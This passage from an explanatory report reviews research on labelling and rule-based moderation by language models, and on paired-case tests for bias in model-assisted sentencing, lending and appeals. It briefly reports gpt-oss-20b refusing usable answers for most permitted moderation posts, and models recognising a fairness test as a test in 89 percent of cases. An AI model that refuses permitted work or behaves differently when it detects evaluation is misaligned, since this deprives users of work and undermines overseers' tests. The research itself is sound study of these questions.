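Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels, using ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the photos and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. They set aside about 30 percent of the objects and compared every model's output with the normative labels for those objects. Under all four codes, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly called more objects violations.

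This comparison favors the models trained on normative labels, because the researchers scored them on the kind of answer they had learned from. It measures how much worse a model performs when a developer wants to reproduce people's judgments about violations but trains it on the wrong labels. It can't show that the normative judgments were correct.

Switching from normative to descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as putting errors into 20 to 40 percent of the training labels, or throwing away 50 to 95 percent of the data. For comments, replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT while keeping the descriptive labels improved accuracy by 2.12 percent. Keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.54 percent. However, the researchers report that the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests, and that which of the two models did better depended on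 the random starting point of training. The comparison is therefore only a hint that labels can matter more than model size.

Both models are tiny by current standards, but a larger one trained on descriptive labels would still learn the extra violations.

### Whether a different threshold would help

If descriptive labels produce too many violations, a developer could raise the threshold, so that a meal might count as a violation only if 14 of 20 people tick a feature, instead of 10. Balagopalan and colleagues report that the difference between the two kinds of label persists across a range of plausible thresholds. Raising the threshold for the descriptive labels alone would still probably remove much of the average excess for meals and pets, because most of the difference there is in one direction.

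A threshold on the descriptive labels would work less well for individual cases. Suppose 14 of 20 people tick a feature for a bowl of cereal, and 14 of 20 tick it for a plate of fried chicken. Among people who have read the policy, 6 of 20 call the cereal a violation and 13 of 20 call the chicken one. Any threshold on the descriptive labels treats the two meals alike, so it must contradict the majority's judgment of one of them. The actual data had this kind of scatter, and the normative labels often fell outside the range that chance would allow given the descriptive ones.

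The right adjustment also differs from rule to rule, and a developer needs some normative labels to find it. The developer could then use those labels to retrain the model, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend, or at least to test it.

### How far the results apply

The 3,373 labellers all lived in the United States or Canada and had approval ratings above 98 percent on Mechanical Turk. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that such a group's answers may vary less than other people's. Professional moderators and judges also have training and experience that these labellers lacked. The researchers picked objects that arguably had at least one forbidden feature, so the average gap would probably be smaller among ordinary posts, most of which are plainly harmless.

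The invented rules were also much simpler than real ones, with no exceptions and no need to judge intent. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderation of images with text, breaks platform policies into rules about content, rules about context, and rules about purpose that modify the others. The ban on slurs that caught the Ecuadorian greeting has an exception of this kind. Checking for forbidden words would produce more errors under such a policy than under a list of three features. But detailed guidance may also leave moderators less room for leniency, which would narrow the gap.

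Nobody knows how many deployed systems have the problem. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that training on factual labels alone is standard practice, but they say companies disclose too little to prove it. They point to systems that enforce a construction site's dress code, monitor online exams and score toxic comments. There is reason to doubt this for content moderation, because platforms also train models on labels from people applying a written policy, and Meta uses its reviewers' past decisions. The suspicion is more plausible for cheap, general-purpose datasets that developers later reuse to enforce a rule.

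### What written guidelines change

People can disagree about normative labels as well as factual ones, and the usual remedy is written guidelines. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third did the same with only a short definition.

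| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9 percent | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7 percent | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5 percent | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It is low for the first group because most posts got the same label, so people would have agreed about 67 percent of the time by chance. Detailed guidelines raised agreement, but the third group, which got only a definition, did no better than the first. This suggests that people given only a definition rely on their own opinions.

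High agreement among labellers doesn't make the guidelines right, and Röttger and colleagues stress that somebody still has to choose whose view the guidelines express. They count it as a benefit that outsiders can read and challenge written guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds that labellers usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they do so for every item.

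Röttger and colleagues call their first group "descriptive" because its labels describe the labellers' own beliefs, and their second "prescriptive" because its labels follow a prescribed view. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both groups were judging facts, since nobody was asked whether a post violated a policy. The difference between judging facts and judging violations seems small for the second group, whose task closely resembles a moderator's. It could still matter if people become more cautious when they know their answer may get a post removed, which neither experiment tested.

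### Whose labels count

Most developers settle disagreements among labellers by majority vote, which can override the judgments of the people a comment is about. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system in which developers explicitly choose whose votes count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 labellers. If any rating above zero counts as toxic, the labellers disagreed 35.9 percent of the time.

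The model learns to predict how each individual labeller would rate a new comment, as a film service predicts what each customer will enjoy. The operator specifies a jury of, say, twelve people, with a certain number of women or conservatives. The software draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each one and takes the median of those averages. The operator can also see who dissented and what change to the jury would reverse the result.

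On a scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. The standard model was especially poor at predicting Black labellers' ratings, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65. A version of jury learning given only labellers' demographic groups had an overall error of 0.81, so much of the improvement came from treating labellers as individuals.

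Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design a jury for an imaginary platform, and analyzed 16 of the results. Their juries included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset and changed 14 percent of the classifications, though the changed classifications aren't necessarily better. The jurors were also simulated. The software predicted people's opinions without anyone asking them, and its predictions may be wrong in unusual cases where a real juror's opinion would have been surprising.

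A jury's verdict also covers only the question the original labellers were asked, which in this dataset was how toxic a comment is. A platform's rule may depend on something else. Detailed guidelines and chosen juries are useful at different stages. While people are still arguing over what a rule should forbid, majority voting hides information that a platform needs. Once the rule is settled, disagreement is more likely to come from unclear guidelines or from someone misapplying them.

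### Language models as labellers

No one appears to have directly replicated the labelling experiment with new human participants. The closest recent work tests language models, which increasingly do the labelling. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 scenarios, each with two equally qualified people from different demographic groups. They asked the models who was likely to get, for example, a job interview, and who should get it.

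Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally much more often when asked to decide than when asked to predict, a difference of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is complete separation. For GPT-5.5 the difference was −0.14, and close to zero once the researchers dropped an instruction to pick one person. Language models can therefore respond very differently to factual and normative questions, but how much depends on the model. This contrast also differs somewhat from the one in the labelling experiment, because predicting what an employer will do is different from checking the facts behind a rule.

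Other studies suggest that language models tend to be stricter than people. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared two model judges with human labellers on whether a response fitted a cultural norm. People said yes for 59 percent of the labels and the models for about 49 percent. The models were stricter in about 86 percent of disagreements, but there were few disagreements (13 of 15 cases for one model and 12 of 14 for the other).

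*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that the language model Haiku flagged comments that address somebody directly 2.9 to 7.8 points too often on several online forums, but not in a set of dialogues where it could see the previous turn. More detailed instructions may help. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a test on posts from the social network Bluesky, detailed rules reduced over-flagging and brought the models closer to human labellers. None of this shows that models are strict for the same reason as the if-then rule, but a developer who replaces human labellers with a model could get a similar excess of violations.

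Models' answers can also vary less than people's, which hides disagreement. Nunes and colleagues gave their stories about rules to four language models, after tuning the randomness of each model's output to match the spread of human answers. The models' answers, like people's, depended on both the wording and the purpose of the rule. But the standard deviation of the answers was 1.16 for people and only about 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. A platform that asks such a model the same question 20 times will see much less disagreement than if it had asked 20 people.

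The lack of expressed doubt matters most when experts disagree. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) compares labels from language models with those of human experts on passages from privacy policies. The models' labels matched the experts' 81.3 percent of the time when all three experts agreed, but matched the majority label only 57.7 percent of the time when they disagreed.

When models do agree, they may be reflecting the views of a narrow group. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 models how many people would agree with each of 400 everyday rules of conduct, and compared the answers with those of 100 Americans. Nine of the models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to the lowest income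 group. Agreement was barely above chance among the models and slightly below chance among the people.

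## Tests of moderation models against written rules

OpenAI points out that a classifier trained on labelled posts never receives the policy behind the labels. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as input with each post and return a verdict with written reasoning, so a platform can change a rule without retraining them.

Suppose the operators of a video game forum write the rule "Posts that promote cheating are violations." A member posts, "My teammate got banned for using an aimbot. Was it at least a good one?" (An aimbot is a program that aims for the player.) A moderation model applying this rule might treat the question as promotion and flag it. Until somebody notices the problem, the model's interpretation of "promote" is in effect the forum's policy. If the operators want such questions to stay up, they can add that "promote" means recommending, selling or linking to a cheat,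 and the new definition applies from the next post on.

Much of OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* is advice on avoiding this. The guide recommends that operators define key terms, avoid words like "generally" and "usually", state which rule wins in a conflict, include four to six short examples near the boundary, and send ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) work best, although the models can process about 10,000 tokens. A platform with a long policy may therefore have to compress it and choose which exceptions to drop.

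OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, so those judgments also influence how it interprets new policies. The models' written reasoning helps people check a decision, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented content that does not reflect the operator's policy.

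In OpenAI's internal test, a model received several policies at once and got credit for a post only if its labels were correct under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model labeled 46.3 percent of posts correctly by this standard, Safety Reasoner 52.2 percent and the general-purpose GPT-5 43.2 percent. Accuracy on each individual policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that is right 86 percent of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, gets all five right only 47 percent of the time. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used.

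### Several violations at once, and rules that change

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on two tasks. In the first, the models had to name every kind of violation in each of 1,400 posts, choosing from 12 categories. Of these posts, 420 were harmless, and most of the others contained at least two violations.

Most models correctly left harmless posts alone but missed the rarer violations. The F1 score used to measure this combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of violations that the model detects). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 with all the labels pooled, but 0.54 with each category weighted equally. Insults appeared 575 times in the data and drug abuse only 34 times, so a model can do well on the pooled score while missing most of the rare violations. Missing a second violation in a post may make no difference if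 the platform simply removes the post. It matters more when the penalty depends on which rule the user broke, or when the user wants to appeal.

The second task used 2,000 posts and four invented sets of rules, each allowing anything it did not forbid. The rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while the rules for esports chat banned only insults about gender and a few kinds of hate and discrimination. Ordinary trash talk therefore broke the shopping rules but not the esports rules. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules but only 0.51 under the esports rules, where nearly half its flags were wrong. Dong and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models react to offensive-sounding words even when the rules permit them.

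The label counts suggest that fewer posts broke the esports rules, which is probably a simpler explanation for part of the drop. When violations are rarer, wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 posts break the shopping rules and 400 break the esports rules. A model that catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 13 percent of permitted posts would have a precision of 0.73 under the shopping rules and 0.61 under the esports rules, even though it applies both equally well.

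Safety training can interfere with moderation. Dong and colleagues excluded OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-20b because it refused to give a usable answer for more than 90 percent of the posts under three of the four rule sets.

Most of the reference answers are the majority label from three models, DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which each labelled every post. Human experts decided the answer only where all three labels differed, which was the case for 30 percent of the posts in the final benchmark. The same three models were also tested on the benchmark, and their scores may be inflated because their own labels helped determine the reference answers.

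More reasoning did not reliably help. Turning on DeepSeek-v3.1's "thinking mode" lowered its category-averaged score on the first task from 0.57 to 0.47 and raised the average time per post from about 10 to 70 seconds. The researchers recommend leaving the mode off, but it raised DeepSeek's score on the second task from 0.60 to 0.65, so a platform with unusual rules might accept the delay. Another model, GLM-4.5, did slightly worse on both tasks with thinking mode on. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average score of six models on the second task by 0.03 and made no difference on the first. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

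### Past removals as the answer key

Reddit's communities write their own rules, and volunteers enforce them. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2021) introduced NormVio, a dataset of about 20,000 Reddit comments that moderators removed, citing the rule broken, and 32,000 that they left up in the same discussions. The full collection covers about 3,200 communities and 25,000 rules.

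Only 55 percent of the removals were for incivility or hate speech, and the rest were for such things as spam, bad formatting and straying off topic. Perspective API, which scores toxicity, missed 42 percent of all violations. Classifiers did much better when Park and colleagues added the community's name to the comment. In a forum about the game *World of Warcraft*, for example, moderators cited a civility rule when they removed a comment that called somebody a "stupid idiot". Another community might have cited a harassment rule, but this forum didn't have one.

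Some of the classifiers also received the text of the rule, an early form of the policy prompt, but Park and colleagues still had to train them on moderators' decisions. The researchers warn that these decisions can reflect moderators' biases, and that the comments left up can include violations nobody caught. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) cites research in which approved and removed comments were hard to tell apart because they had so much in common, including insults.

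A model scored on its agreement with moderators can lose points for correct decisions. Suppose 20 of 100 comments break a rule. The moderators remove 12 of these, miss the other 8, and wrongly remove 3 acceptable comments. A model that identifies exactly the 20 violations agrees with the moderators on 89 comments, while a model that copies all their decisions, including the 11 mistakes, agrees on all 100.

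Some benchmarks use labels based on written policies instead of past removals. *RuleSafe-VL* takes its rules from the published policies of platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, and experts review and settle every label. *HateModerate* (2023) tests detectors against Facebook's hate speech policies, and every detector in its first round failed to some degree, including Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool. Such labels are better evidence than past removals of what a policy requires, although they still depend on how the labellers interpret it. They are weaker evidence of how a community actually enforces its rules.

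### Adding past decisions to the prompt

A model can also receive past decisions as well as the written rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this with two "System One Models", Jev and Laya. Such models take instructions in ordinary language but choose from a list of answers or return a probability instead of writing text. In the main comparison, each model judged posts with the written rules alone, then with the rules plus the five most similar past cases and their outcomes.

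One benchmark, PluRule, pairs Reddit comments from the same discussion, one that broke a named rule and one that counts as compliant. The other, a cleaned version of HateModerate, has 3,302 test sentences and 41 policy labels. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, where the model either named the right rule or correctly answered that no rule was broken.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past cases |
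|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule, test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| HateModerate | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Past cases raised Jev's scores by 5 to 22 points. They helped Laya much less, and in the largest communities they made it slightly worse.

Half the comments in PluRule are compliant, so a program that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50 percent. Jev, given only the rules, scored below 50 percent on the test set. GPT-5.2, which also had the surrounding discussion and images, scored 57.7 percent in its best published result. However, a program that never finds a violation is useless for moderation, while Jev named the right rule for 35 percent of the violations.

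The HateModerate results show more clearly what past cases add. With only the written policy, Jev caught 98 percent of the violations but also flagged about 68 percent of the permitted sentences, as calculated from its reported precision and recall. Adding past cases reduced the share of permitted sentences flagged to about 52 percent. The researchers also tested Jev without the policy and replaced the category names with arbitrary codes, so it saw only similar sentences and their coded outcomes. It then flagged about 30 percent of the permitted sentences and still caught 93 percent of the violations. Jev was therefore better at separating violations from permitted speech with the cases alone. It named the right category more often when it had both the policy and the cases, partly because without the policy it could choose only from the categories in the five cases.

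These error rates would cause more trouble on a real platform, where most posts are harmless. In the six largest communities, Jev with rules and past cases caught 74 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged about 32 percent of the compliant comments. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary comments broke a rule and the error rates stayed the same, Jev would flag 37 violations and about 306 acceptable comments, so only 11 percent of its flags would be right. In the published results for the set of Bluesky posts described earlier, which Mazzoni and Failla reprint, GPT-5.6's F1 score similarly fell from 0.92 on a group of moderated posts to 0.41 on a random sample.

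A platform could use the model's decisions only when its reported confidence is high and send all other comments to people. On the PluRule test set, Jev's reported confidence was at least 80 percent for 41 percent of its decisions, and 32 percent of those were wrong. With that threshold, people would have to review the other 59 percent of comments.

### When a rule and past decisions conflict

In this invented example, a cycling forum has a written rule, "No links to shops." A member asks where to find a brake lever for a 1980s bicycle, and another replies with a link to a shop that sells one. The software retrieves the five most similar past replies. Moderators left four up and removed one.

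A model given only the rule would remove the reply, while one given only the past cases would probably leave it up. If a model has both, the result depends on how much weight it gives each. Mazzoni and Failla leave the question of when a model should rely on past cases and when on the written policy to future research.

Whether the model should remove the reply depends on why the four links stayed up. Perhaps the moderators welcome helpful links and haven't updated the rule, in which case removing the reply would go against the forum's own standards. Perhaps nobody reported the links, and they are missed violations. Or the forum may have adopted the rule last month, after a wave of spam, so the old decisions no longer count. The five past replies and their outcomes would look the same in every case. If the moderators had again done nothing, a benchmark that treats their decisions as correct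 would count leaving the reply up as the right answer, whatever the reason.

The forum can make the conflict easier to resolve by recording the date and reason for each decision and stating in the prompt whether the rule or the past cases take priority. It also has to retrieve the right cases. Lawyers who argue from precedent must decide which features make two cases alike, but the software in this study ranked cases by a numerical measure of text similarity, so the closest matches for a contemptuous use of "cholo" might all be affectionate uses.

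### Disagreement between models

Two models can be about equally accurate and still disagree on most posts. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and Laya on 14,123 posts from the HateXplain dataset that labellers had marked as offensive or normal. Without any written policy or past cases, Jev labelled 59.8 percent of the posts correctly and Laya 59.6 percent. Labelling every post normal would have scored 58 percent. The models' precision and recall imply that Jev labelled about 74 percent of the posts offensive and Laya only about 4 percent, so they must have disagreed on at least 70 percent of the posts.

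The form of the question mattered almost as much. When the researchers asked Laya for a probability and counted anything above 0.5 as offensive, it flagged 61 percent of the same posts. A user's post could therefore stay up or come down because of a technical choice unrelated to the platform's rules.

Laya may be an extreme case, and two models are too few to show how much the leading language models disagree. The GMP benchmark doesn't measure this either, because Dong and colleagues selected the posts so that the three labelling models each gave a different answer for 30 percent of them.

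### Dialects and smaller languages

If labellers mistake a dialect's ordinary expressions for abuse, a classifier trained on their labels will learn the same mistake. Mazzoni and Failla cite *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) as part of the evidence that classifiers inherit such biases and give disproportionate scores to dialect. They also cite a 2025 paper by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, which reports that Perspective API wrongly scores German as more toxic. A platform that puts its policy in the prompt no longer depends on its own old labels, but the model still applies whatever it learned about a dialect in training.

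OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general exam questions rather than moderation decisions. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3 percent of the questions correctly in Spanish and 60.2 percent in Yoruba, a West African language. A model that is weaker in a language will probably also make more moderation mistakes in that language, though OpenAI says the test does not directly measure this. OpenAI's user guide recommends human review, especially where regional or language differences make a case ambiguous.

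GMP and NormVio contain only English text. *Multilingual Content Moderation* criticizes earlier studies of Reddit for discarding communities in other languages, and adds German, French and Spanish. Good results in these languages would be of little help to a platform in Kenya that needs to know whether a model understands "tugeges", a word on which Meta has changed its position.

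## Experiments that change one detail of a criminal case or loan application

Researchers can check whether a decision depends on something that should be ignored under the law or the lender's policy, even when they don't know what the right decision is. The moderation benchmarks had reference answers, though flawed ones. There are no reference answers for what sentence a burglar deserves, and lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

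In a paired-case test, a researcher writes a bus driver's application for an $8,000 loan twice, with the same income, debts and payment history, once under the name Emily Walsh and once under the name Lakisha Robinson. The model judges each version in a separate session, so it can't compare them. If it approves Emily and refuses Lakisha, the cause must be the name or chance. To tell these apart, the researcher repeats the test with many applications and names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) traces the method to studies that sent employers fictitious job applications under different names.

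Suppose a model judges 1,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and makes the same decision on both versions in 1,470 of them. In the other 30, it refuses only the applicant with the Black name 20 times and only the one with the White name 10 times. The gap in approval rates is 10 in 1,500, or about 0.7 percentage points. A split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if names made no difference, so most researchers would report no significant bias. If the gap were real, a lender that used the model on 100,000 Black applicants would refuse about 670 more of them because of their names.

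A model can also pass the test and still harm a group. The test can detect disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, but not disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more without sufficient justification. The bank described earlier that scored everyone by zip code would pass any test that changes only names, because names don't affect its scores.

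Names are an imperfect signal of race. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that names also suggest social class, and that some models may detect the racial signal better than others. A model that ignores names might still react to dialect or a photograph.

### Chinese criminal cases in 177,100 versions

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built JudiFair, a paired-case test for sentencing, from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They chose 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values in total, which gives 177,100 versions of the cases. Some attributes describe people, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's religion, and others concern procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out cases where the law makes an attribute relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

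Researchers told 16 language models to act as a judge who knows Chinese law and to give a sentence in months. The models came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most were small or mid-sized. The main test used 15 of them, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero.

Hu and colleagues use three measures. One of them, inconsistency, is the share of cases in which the sentence changes in either direction when the attribute changes. The median model changed its sentence in 17 percent of cases, and models ranged from 7.5 to 59 percent.

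Bias is a change that leans one way. For each attribute, the researchers fitted the equation

$$\ln(\text{sentence}+1) = \gamma + \alpha \cdot \text{Treated} + \beta_{\text{case}} + \varepsilon,$$

where "Treated" is 1 if the case has the altered value (say, a female defendant) and 0 if it has the reference value (male). The term $\beta_{\text{case}}$ absorbs everything particular to a case, so $\alpha$ reflects only differences between versions of the same case. An $\alpha$ of 0.10 means a sentence about 11 percent longer.

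Imbalanced inaccuracy means that a model's sentences are further from the real judges' sentences for one group than for another. In an example from Hu and colleagues, judges sentence both men and women to 150 months, while a model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both sexes. If it gave men 150 and women 200, it would be both biased and more inaccurate for women. A weakness of this measure is that the judge sentenced only the original defendant, so researchers must use that sentence to assess the model's output for the altered version too.

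Each model was tested for bias in 96 comparisons. At a 10 percent significance level, chance alone would make about 10 of them significant. The models had between 12 and 39 significant results, and only LFM 40B, with 12, was within the range that chance could easily produce. By the researchers' count, 14 of the 15 models also had more imbalanced inaccuracy than chance would explain.

Most of the individual effects are modest. The table converts some of the reported values of $\alpha$ into approximate percentage changes in the sentence.

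| Model | Woman instead of man | Ethnic minority instead of Han Chinese | Defendant with no savings instead of a million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | −3 | +2 | −5 |
| GLM 4 Flash | +6 | −9 | −11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +11 | −10 | not significant |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11 | −12 | −5 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | +4 | −6 | −6 |

On a five-year sentence, 11 percent is almost seven months. Hu and colleagues say the models' biases tend to mirror those of human judges, and give leniency toward women as an example. But in their own figures, four of the five models above gave women longer sentences. The models are all sensitive to details that should not matter, but the direction of the effect often depends on the model.

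Some details that changed the sentence have no obvious connection to the crime. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave sentences about 12 percent longer when the presiding judge had no savings instead of a million yuan. The level of the court was among the attributes that most often changed the sentence, but higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may treat a high court as a sign that the crime was worse than the description suggests. That is still a mistake when the facts are the same, but it is a different problem from prejudice against a group.

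### Accuracy and bias in the sentencing test

Models that predicted judges' sentences more accurately had more significant biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn patterns from real sentences, including unfair ones. Suppose judges gave local burglars 40 months and migrant burglars 44 months for the same crime. A model that gives everyone 42 months is off by two months, while a model that gives 40 and 44 matches the real sentences exactly but copies the judges' bias.

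The reasoning is sound for any system that developers train to imitate past sentences, but JudiFair is weak evidence for it. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the number of biases and the average error in months is −0.70. Without LFM 40B, it falls to −0.42 and is no longer statistically significant. LFM 40B missed the real sentence by 111 months on average and changed its answer in 59 percent of comparisons. Random variation in a model this erratic can hide a strong bias.

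The researchers acknowledge that randomness may mask bias. When they raised the temperature to 1, the models became much less consistent, and the number of significant biases generally fell. This doesn't help a court, because the sentences become more arbitrary rather than fairer. Several models also reacted to the judge's sexual orientation, which is hard to explain as imitation because Chinese judgments do not normally record it.

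None of the models came close to matching the judges' sentences. The average error was 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219 percent. A sentence can't be shorter than zero, so a model that is too lenient can be wrong by at most 100 percent. An average of 219 percent means that many sentences were far too harsh, for example two years where the judge gave six months. These figures can't be applied to the tools that courts use to recommend sentences, because those tools have different designs.

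### The same appeal before judges and a language model

JudiFair compares models with the sentences in old case files, but it can't show whether a judge would have reacted to the same change. A judge would notice the same case coming back with one word altered, so researchers have to give different versions to different judges and compare the groups.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The case was an invented appeal over international war crimes. Its four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

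Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges responded more to sympathy than to precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment responded like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran rewrote the prompt in several ways to make the model behave more like the judges, with little success.

A sequel, *Silicon Formalism*, compares GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the judge must decide which jurisdiction's law applies to a passenger hurt in a friend's car, and the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic each side was, and whether the law was a rigid rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 got the answer right every time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026,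 reports that the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

One reading is that the model is the better judge. A defendant should not win an appeal because he is likable, and people who plan their affairs around the law need courts to apply it predictably. The case for consistency is strong when the question is which jurisdiction's law governs a car accident.

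The other reading is that judges may have learned from experience when strictly applying the law produces a bad result. Posner and Saran point out that the students followed precedent more closely than the judges did, yet most people would not consider the students qualified to be judges. In his lecture, Posner argued that language models learn from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. A *Washington Post* column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* raises the question of whether the judges' fallibility and their wisdom might be the same thing.

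The experiments can't show which of these readings is right, because a paired-case test measures only whether a detail changes the decision, and someone must decide beforehand whether it should. Sympathy for a party has little place in choosing which jurisdiction's law applies, but a judge sentencing the 23-year-old burglar may have good reason to consider that he looks after a sick parent, and a model that ignored this would be following the wrong norm.

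GPT-4o showed no reaction to sympathy in the war crimes experiment, while models in JudiFair reacted to the judge's savings. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured outcomes differently. JudiFair measured sentences in months, which can reveal a shift of 3 percent. The war crimes experiment recorded only whether the court granted or rejected an appeal, which hides any influence too small to reverse the outcome. It also used a single case, and if each judge saw one version, only about eight judges saw each. It can reveal large effects in that case but provides little evidence about small ones or about other kinds of law.

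### Foreign names in bank statements

Lenders do not normally use language models as stand-alone credit scorers. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that conventional statistical models usually do better on tabular data. Language models are more useful for reading documents, and some mortgage firms have given their loan officers assistants that do this.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as assistants of this kind, using invented bank statements based on the statistics of 300 real ones. The models answered questions from loan officers' work, such as which deposits count as large. The best model scored about 81 out of 100. On questions about transactions, the most common error was listing too many transactions.

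To test for bias, Toles and colleagues added a deposit to a statement and changed only the sender's name. They then asked, "Which list of deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin?"

| Sender's name | Share of deposits that the models listed as possibly foreign |
|---|---|
| English | 15.7 percent |
| Spanish or French | 46.4 percent |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in its own script | 92.4 percent |
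| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in the Latin alphabet | 52.9 percent |

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro never flagged an English name. Gemini, DeepSeek and two other models flagged names in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese script in all 120 cases.

Part of the effect may be reasonable, since the models were asked what *could* be foreign, and Arabic script on an American bank statement might be a real clue. But when the same names were written in the Latin alphabet, the models still flagged them more than three times as often as English names. If the bus driver's cousin Fatima lives two streets away and pays back $600, the assistant may list the deposit as foreign just because of her name.

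The test doesn't cover what a loan officer does with the list. The officer might ask the bus driver for extra paperwork, refuse her, or recognize the mistake and move on. Finding out would require watching loan officers at work, which none of the paired-case tests described here does. Toles and colleagues also built a version of the assistant that rates its confidence in each transaction and drops the doubtful ones. Its bias against non-English names was equal to or lower than that of the original models.

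### Names on loan applications

Vohra and Ravikiran tested a finding about charitable aid from Lukk (2026), who reported that the same models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this were true in general, a lender could make a model look fair or unfair by choosing the format.

Their audit covers hiring, lending and medical triage. For each area, the researchers took 12 profiles without names, such as a consumer credit file, and paired each with 40 names that signal race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. The audit took 40,726 requests.

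The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups in three settings and three formats. About two of the 36 would look significant by chance alone, so the researchers applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. None of the comparisons was significant after the correction.

Names may still have had an effect. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings averaged 0.047 points higher than White applicants', equivalent to one extra point for one applicant in 21. That difference was significant before the correction, as was the one for lending. The audit can rule out an effect on ratings as large as the 0.09-point advantage in the charitable-aid study in all three settings. It can't rule out a ranking penalty for loan applicants as large as that study's 0.067 places, because the smallest penalty it could reliably detect in lending was 0.132 places.

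In the most obvious version of the test, the models had to rank four applications that were identical except for names from four racial groups, and they ranked them as tied every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They also gave a tie every time when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties do not show whether the models were hiding a racial preference.

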